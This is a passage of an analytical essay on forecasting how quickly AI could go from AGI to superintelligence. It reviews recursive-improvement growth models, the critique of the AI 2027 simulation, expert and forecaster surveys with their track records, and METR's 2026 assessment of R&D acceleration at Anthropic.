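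It is also unclear what A should measure. A lab can improve its AI by making the same system need less computing power or by making a more capable one, and the equation treats both as extra researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models them separately. Efficiency gains let each chip do more AI research, while capability gains shrink the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The model assumes that the tasks complement each other, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. If humans still have to do a tenth of the work, running more copies of the same AI soon stops helping. The model doesn't cover shortages of chips for training or experiments.

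The estimates of r apply only once AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate progress without more people or chips. They calculate that, for that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has actually added 9% since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun, but that the gain per point has been rising. Better data would help a lot, because AI companies don't publish what share of their research budgets they spend on running AI researchers.

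Cunningham and colleagues also describe how acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose a training process has two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that step 100 times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. For a while, the measurements would have looked like the start of an explosion, but further work on the same step can save at most another $500,000.

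Acceleration might also be confined to tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. AI could then become far better than people at optimizing AI systems without becoming much better at running a company or a hospital. That would satisfy the equations for runaway progress in software, but the resulting systems would still fall well short of ASI.

### How much research depends on chips

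The feedback model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. An AI workforce could double in a few months through better software, but companies can't double their supply of chips that quickly. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labor can replace chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily chips and staff can replace each other in research. Suppose staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips. If companies respond by raising the ratio of chips to staff by more than 1%, σ is above 1, and a huge AI workforce could make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, research needs both, and extra researchers without extra chips eventually achieve little.

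If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu find the same condition for an explosion as before, that λ must exceed β. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they counted all research computing power alike, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes computing power and labor good substitutes. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically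 indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

The same data can support opposite conclusions about whether computing power substitutes for labor. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of one experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. A company with ten times as many chips and models ten times as large can run no more large experiments than before.

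The data can't settle which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over time.

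The higher estimate is fragile too. Whitfill and Wu report that their results were qualitatively similar in every check. But in one check, a different way of calculating chip prices lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value of 1 that separates the two cases. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Chips and the wider economy

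A shortage of chips would matter less if AI also sped up chip design and production. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research that make one another more productive, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so it can happen even when software research alone would not be enough.

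In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The singularity is the point at which the model's equations break down, so its date is a poor forecast of when ASI would arrive. The simulation shows that a small amount of automation elsewhere can add to the effect of automated software research. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't change the result as long as automation spreads fast enough, but how fast it would spread is one of the main things a forecaster would like to know.

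Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three loops would keep progress accelerating on its own: about 50% for software improvements, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. Since any one of them would be enough, the chance of acceleration is at least 80% on these estimates, but the chance of a short transition could be lower. A lab can put better software to use within weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build, so progress driven by factories could accelerate and still take a decade or more to reach ASI.

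### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

To turn equations into a distribution over dates, a forecaster has to choose many values at once. *AI 2027* used a simulation of this kind, published in April 2025. It covered the years before AI could fully take over coding, but half of it relied on an accelerating curve like those in models of the transition. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the code.

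The simulation tracked AI's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon started at 15 minutes. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

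*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* points out that the simulation's most likely date for superhuman coders doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. When a Reddit user set the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date, with a median of 2035.

An infinite horizon isn't absurd in itself because, as Ord notes, it would only mean that AI never fails at the kinds of tasks in the test, which is very different from infinite intelligence. The problem is the date, which depends on two numbers, and the original simulation allowed for no uncertainty in the 10%. At 5% the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15% after 30 months.

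The choice of curve also mattered more than a large disagreement between the forecasters. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough, a roughly 80-fold difference in working hours. If the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, AI would reach Lifland's threshold more than two years after Jurkovic's. On the accelerating curve, it would reach Lifland's within eight months of Jurkovic's.

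titotal accepted that a formula can be useful for a while even if it eventually breaks down, but found the reasons for this one weak. The forecasters had argued, for example, that progress was speeding up because companies now released models sooner after training them. titotal replied that shorter delays make progress between releases look faster than it really was. Lifland and Kokotajlo dropped the argument.

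They also promised to fix several other mistakes and paid titotal $500, but they rejected the main conclusion. They thought a model should include important effects even without data to estimate them, and that theirs was the least bad one available. Lifland had already released an updated version that June, which treated the 10% as uncertain and still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

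The dispute does show one benefit of publishing the code, which is that people can change an assumption they doubt and rerun the simulation, as they can't with a forecaster's intuition. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes an earlier attempt to run the simulation with almost no chance of the accelerating curve, because the curve looked suspicious.

### The AI Futures Model

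In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with one that continues to ASI. The new model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it can do all the research on AI software, and the third stage covers its improvement up to ASI and beyond. In all three stages, progress depends on the supply of chips, the number of human researchers, how much AI helps and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

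Some values come from data, such as trends in computing power and METR's measurements of time horizons. Others are what the group calls "intuitive guesses". To produce a forecast, each forecaster gives a range for every uncertain value. The computer picks one value from each range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. If ASI follows automated coding within a year in 26% of the runs, the simulated probability is 26%.

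That was the result with Lifland's values, and 43% of runs reached ASI within three years. Lifland then raised these figures to the 30% and 60% that the group published as Lifland's forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI-designed chips and automated chip factories, and because companies might switch to research that needs fewer experiments. So more than a quarter of the 60% came from judgments about things outside the simulation. Lifland also expected unknown errors in the model to make the transition slower, but thought the reasons for expecting a faster one were stronger.

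Whether the transition takes months depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, a comparison like the one between λ and β. In the median case, if nothing else improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38% of runs. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling had been about 30% shorter than the last.

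The new model put superhuman coders about five years later than the accelerating version of the old one. It gave only a 9% chance that they would arrive before the old model's median date, compared with 50% in the old model. The group attributed most of the change to better modeling and less to new evidence. The old version had not properly accounted for research getting harder, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Fixing how the model handled AI's help with research accounted for about two of the five years, and including the chips needed for experiments added about one more.

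### The revision of August 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to estimate when AI will automate coding. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

One version of the programming method is simple enough to work out by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that automated coding would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. In this version, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so automated coding would arrive in May 2028.

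The forecast date depends heavily on the estimate of today's speed-up. An Anthropic staff survey suggested that programmers were four times as fast, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029.

Lifland and colleagues also made the simulation include the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. This is one of the delays that Ord emphasizes, and it reduced the chance of a very fast transition. Their August forecasts for automated coding, assuming development goes as fast as the technology allows, were:

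| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who work together on the same equations gave 90% dates up to forty years apart, so the model leaves a lot of room for judgment.

Halstead also manually adjusted the gap after automated coding. Halstead gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months before AI could match top experts, to allow for slow steps that nobody had thought of. Most of them also got a maximum of two, five or ten years, because AI might speed up the production of chips. These guesses are reasonable, but they set the shortest and longest transitions that many of the runs could produce.

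### What a simulation leaves out

A simulated distribution shows parameter uncertainty, which is how uncertain the date would be if the equations were right and the forecaster had chosen sensible ranges for the parameters. Model uncertainty is the chance that the equations are wrong or omit something important, and running more simulations doesn't reduce it. The range of dates from the old *AI 2027* model didn't allow for a bug in the code. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes over how to model the period after automated coding mattered more than evidence about particular parameter values.

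Data from the early part of the transition may not settle those disputes. Suppose AI technology grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone who uses the standard feedback equation would predict a singularity, but if the monthly rate just keeps rising by ten points, growth speeds up forever without becoming infinite. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity unless the researcher already assumes what kind of curve the growth follows.

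Agreement between models is less reassuring when they share assumptions. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that three methods, based on time horizons, programming speed and revenue, gave similar dates for automated coding. But the same people chose the values for all three, and the rest of the model was the same. Similarly, Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu, and Davidson and colleagues all build on economists' models in which ideas get harder to find. If those models fail at the speed of automated AI research, the results of all three papers could be wrong.

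A forecaster can allow for errors in a growth model by estimating how likely the model is to be roughly right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Suppose a simulation gives a 43% chance of ASI within three years of automated coding, and the forecaster thinks there's a 60% chance that the model is roughly right. If they would estimate 20% without the model, the combined probability is 0.6 × 43% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 34%. If they would estimate 70%, the combined probability is about 54%. The simulation's result is the same in both cases, so readers need to see the result and the forecaster's adjustment separately, as Lifland published them.

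## How well experts and forecasting panels have done

Even a forecast from a growth model depends partly on its author's judgment. Researchers have been collecting other people's judgments about the speed of the transition since 2012. We therefore know roughly what experts and keen forecasters expect, but it's much harder to tell how far to trust their forecasts.

### Forecasts of the gap itself

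*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 of people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey from October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI venues and were about 15% of the researchers contacted, but only some of them were asked about the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

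Both teams asked respondents to suppose that AI had reached a human-level milestone and estimate how likely it was to reach a much higher one within 2 years and within 30 years.

| Survey | The clock starts when AI can | The clock stops when AI is | Median, 2 years | Median, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | do most professions as well as a typical human | far better than every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
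| Grace and colleagues | do every task better and more cheaply than people | vastly better than humans in all professions | 10% | 60% |

Neither survey's finishing point is ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because both compare AI with individuals instead of organizations. The surveys also have different starting points, with the earlier one starting at about the level of AGI and the later one well above it.

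The overall medians in the earlier survey depend on who replied. The most cited authors gave medians of 5% for the shorter period and 50% for thirty years, while people from the AGI conferences gave 15% and 90%. The conference-goers were more than twice as likely to reply as the cited authors and supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The overall thirty-year median of 75% is higher than the median in any of the three groups other than the conference-goers.

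Grace and colleagues also asked more directly about an intelligence explosion. They presented the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave a roughly even chance (41–60%) that this argument was broadly correct. Respondents also gave median probabilities of 20% that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years and 80% that it would do so within thirty. They therefore thought much faster progress was more likely than vastly superhuman AI.

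Only one of these medians has changed since 2016: the thirty-year figure for vastly superhuman AI, which rose from 50% to 60%. The two-year figure was 10% both before and after ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom also got 10%, though they defined the start and end of the transition differently. I suspect that many respondents generally felt that a fast transition was unlikely but possible, and would have said about 10% for any similar interval.

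Users of Metaculus expect a much faster transition. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the user casens (2021) asked how long the first superintelligent AI would take to follow a "weak" AGI. The median forecast was 42.2 months when 283 people had answered, 29.9 months when 320 had, and 32.6 months in late October 2025, when 332 had. The 29.9-month forecast was very broad. It gave a quarter of the probability to gaps shorter than about 8 months and a quarter to gaps longer than ten years, including 12% to gaps longer than fifty years.

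That forecast implies a chance of roughly 45% within two years, compared with 10% in the surveys. The lower starting point can't explain the difference, since measuring from an earlier point should make the transition longer. People who choose to answer a question about superintelligence may be unusually ready to expect it. They also have little reason to answer carefully, because the question stays open until 2150.

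### How wording changes the dates

The 2023 survey's combined forecasts also gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of the full automation of labor by 2116. The 69-year difference is strange, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though different people answered the two questions, because it was over sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. They point out that the people asked about labor first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may well choose a later date. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that no major disruption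 would hold science back.

Even with one definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. That 17-year gap is slightly larger than the ten to fifteen years by which Sarma and colleagues say framing can shift estimates within a single definition.

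A wording effect of 17 years is longer than the whole transition in many forecasts. Wording may also have affected the answers about the transition's length, because both surveys reported them for fixed periods of 2 and 30 years, and questions about fixed periods produced the later dates for human-level AI. If researchers had asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the answers might have implied a shorter transition.

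Averaging thousands of answers reduces random errors, but not an error that the wording causes in nearly everyone. Few respondents specialized in forecasting AI, and only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects and the wide disagreement as signs that the respondents weren't accurate forecasters across the range of questions.

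### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 the institute asked both groups when AGI would arrive and published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The institute's strict definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. Panel votes are also meant to settle the disputed scenario question, which the institute has since described more accurately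 in *Introducing LEAP*.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Quoting "2050" without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they are. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

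The panel's date of 2050 is more than twenty years later than Lifland and colleagues' 2027, but the panel was forecasting AGI, while Lifland and colleagues were forecasting a superhuman AI researcher. The AI researcher has to excel at only one job, and a company could run it in secret at enormous expense. The panel's AGI also has to outdo most lawyers, architects and financial advisers, be on sale at a limited price, and be widely recognized. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The panel assumes only that AGI arrives this century, so its date allows for futures in which governments halt development for twenty years.

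Someone could accept both dates, but would have to expect a long wait or a serious slowdown between them. Anyone who thinks an AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that can do every other job disagrees with the panel. The published medians don't show whether the panel expects the AI researcher to arrive later than that person does or expects the next step to take longer.

### Forecasts more than five years ahead

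Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old long-range forecasts to check and found that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it beat people at chess.

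Other forecasts were precise but came without probabilities. If half of a forecaster's predictions came true, a reader couldn't tell whether the forecaster had been well calibrated, with 50% confidence in each, or overconfident, with 90%. Muehlhauser could rarely compare forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that the trend would continue, so it was hard to tell whether accurate forecasts reflected skill or easy questions. The organizers of even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked how accurate the forecasts were.

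*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked a few dozen people for the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The forecasters included both specialists in these subjects and non-specialists. By 2022, all of the questions had answers.

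The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better, along with the scores of two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change. The other assigns every country a probability of change equal to the share of countries that did change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | Specialists | Non-specialists | No change | True average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
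| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The specialists showed skill in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened. On average, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about two percentage points and underestimated border changes by about two.

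I think the study is good evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is sometimes possible, but weak evidence that anyone can forecast the transition from AGI to superintelligence. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers. The specialists could also study decades of earlier weapons programs, an advantage that forecasters of the transition lack.

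### AI forecasts that have resolved

Forecasters have a larger track record on shorter-term AI questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities they gave for four AI results with what happened.

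| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On the Olympiad alone, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

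The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The choice of questions favored these rules somewhat, because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

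Other results suggest that moving every AI forecast earlier would be too simple a correction. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed 111 forecasts commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had clearly resolved by June 2023. When forecasters were too optimistic about AI, they were usually far too optimistic. The true value was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of their distribution than between the 10th percentile and the median.

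One-year forecasts for 2025 did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds one large miss among the benchmarks. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had reasoned that the test was hard and had not extrapolated from its trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might look dangerous.

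Within weeks, AI came close to a level that experts expected it to reach by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes, slightly below the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left.

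### Why one event can't show calibration

The Olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters are badly calibrated, because a single event has a frequency of either 0% or 100%, and no probability in between can match it. If ASI follows AGI within two years, forecasters who gave that a 90% chance will score better than those who gave it 10%. But nobody will be able to tell from that one outcome whether 90% was the right probability or whether a fast transition was unlikely and happened by chance.

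Tetlock and colleagues had the same difficulty with nuclear war. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, which seems to favor the forecasters who thought the risk was low, but even with a 5% risk every year, there would have been a 28% chance (0.95^25) of no use in those 25 years. They also calculated how a war by 2007 would have changed the scores. The proliferation specialists, who had given lower probabilities of war, had an actual average Brier score of 0.01, better than the others' 0.06. With a war, their score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

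A set of related events can test calibration better, provided the set is large and the events are reasonably independent. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of 20 independent AI milestones. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 16 will happen, though anything from 13 to 19 would be unremarkable. If only 8 happened, the forecaster was clearly overconfident. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament are far too few for such a test, and rapid improvement in language models drove them all, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

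### What to do about a thin record

This record is a good reason not to trust a number for the length of the transition just because an expert or a superforecaster gave it, but I don't think it shows that nobody should publish one. Tetlock's specialists made useful 25-year forecasts on one subject, and Muehlhauser learned so little partly because earlier forecasters had left out their probabilities. If today's forecasters leave them out too, anyone who repeats the exercise in 2045 will have the same trouble.

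The track record gives more support to wider distributions. The superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad was giving a gold such a low probability, rather than thinking it unlikely. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 2% gets a penalty of 3.91 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 10% gets 2.30 or 0.11. Forecasting 10% therefore gives a lower average penalty if such events happen more than about one time in twenty.

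Widening a forecast of the gap between AGI and superintelligence means allowing for both shorter and longer gaps, because forecasters have missed in both directions. In 2013, the most cited authors gave a 5% chance of a much more capable AI within two years of human-level AI, while Metaculus users have given about 45%. The two groups were judging different milestones, but anyone who says 1% or 95% should be able to explain what nearly all of these people have missed. A forecast can also be too wide to be useful. Spreading the probability evenly from one month to a hundred years will seldom help anyone, even though the forecaster will seldom be badly surprised.

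Scoring nearer milestones is the only one of these responses that would improve the record, and some of this is already happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a set of questions designed around the possibility that AI-driven research leads to an explosion in capabilities. Questions about intervals would be even more useful. Forecasters could predict, for each of thirty fields, how long AI will take to go from matching a typical professional to beating the best team. Many of those intervals would end before ASI arrived, and they resemble the transition more closely than a benchmark score does.

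However, people who forecast near milestones well may not forecast distant ones well. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so the scores were no guide to whose long-term views to trust. Those views were about catastrophes, not the speed of AI progress, and few of the resolved questions concerned AI. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

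## What evidence would justify or change a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast of the transition from AGI to superintelligence until the transition is over, but forecasters can revise it as evidence comes in. How far they should revise it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the transition will take less than a year. The forecaster then observes something three times as likely before a transition that short as before a longer one. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. If the observation had been equally likely either way, the forecast should have stayed at 20%, however impressive it was.

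Failing to observe something is evidence too. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast transition a 20% chance, and a particular observation has a 60% chance of appearing within a year if the transition will be fast and a 20% chance if it will be slow. The forecast should rise to 43% if the observation appears and fall to 11% if it doesn't. The chance of seeing it is 28% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2), so the forecaster's expected forecast a year from now is still 20% (0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% ≈ 20%). A forecaster who expects next year's news to raise the forecast on average should therefore raise it now.

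### Figures that would rise either way

Many figures people quote as signs of an intelligence explosion have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because they would probably also rise before a slow transition.

For example, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company has 90% of the revenue and triples it every year while the other grows tenfold, the total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd thinks the crucial question is whether Anthropic can keep growing nearly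 tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.

Counts of activity have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributes per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each human workday, which means, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, that agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours per eight-hour human day. Ten hours spent on a hopeless approach raise that figure as much as ten hours that lead to a discovery.

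Staff surveys are hard to interpret, whether they suggest a low risk or a large speedup. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticized Anthropic for citing a staff survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. By October, Anthropic employees were saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence too, because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

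### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most influential evidence of 2026 came from METR's investigation of Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied the company's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

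The main public measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends on the method and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

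Whether an index shows that progress is speeding up also depends on its scale. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, then 110 a year later, then 130 the year after. The pace of progress has doubled only if each point represents the same amount of improvement. A benchmark can reliably show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more of it if AI was supplying more ideas to test. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) illustrates the effect with a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI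 doubles the effective labor and the company also doubles the computing power for experiments, progress doubles. Without the extra computing power, it rises only 1.46-fold. Tadepalli's adjustment brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

The number of chips a company has matters for a forecast of the transition because the company can move chips from other uses to experiments only until it runs out.

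METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence of any that would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. This finding is more relevant to the length of the transition than the twofold estimate is, but METR was not confident in it, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. AI also could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

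A forecaster would expect a twofold speed-up shortly before a fast transition, but would also see one if AI were about to finish improving the easy parts of research and get stuck on the rest. If the speed-up is twice as likely in the first case as in the second, the forecaster should raise the probability of a fast transition from 20% to 33%. If it is only one and a half times as likely, the probability should rise to 27%.

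### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details about the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

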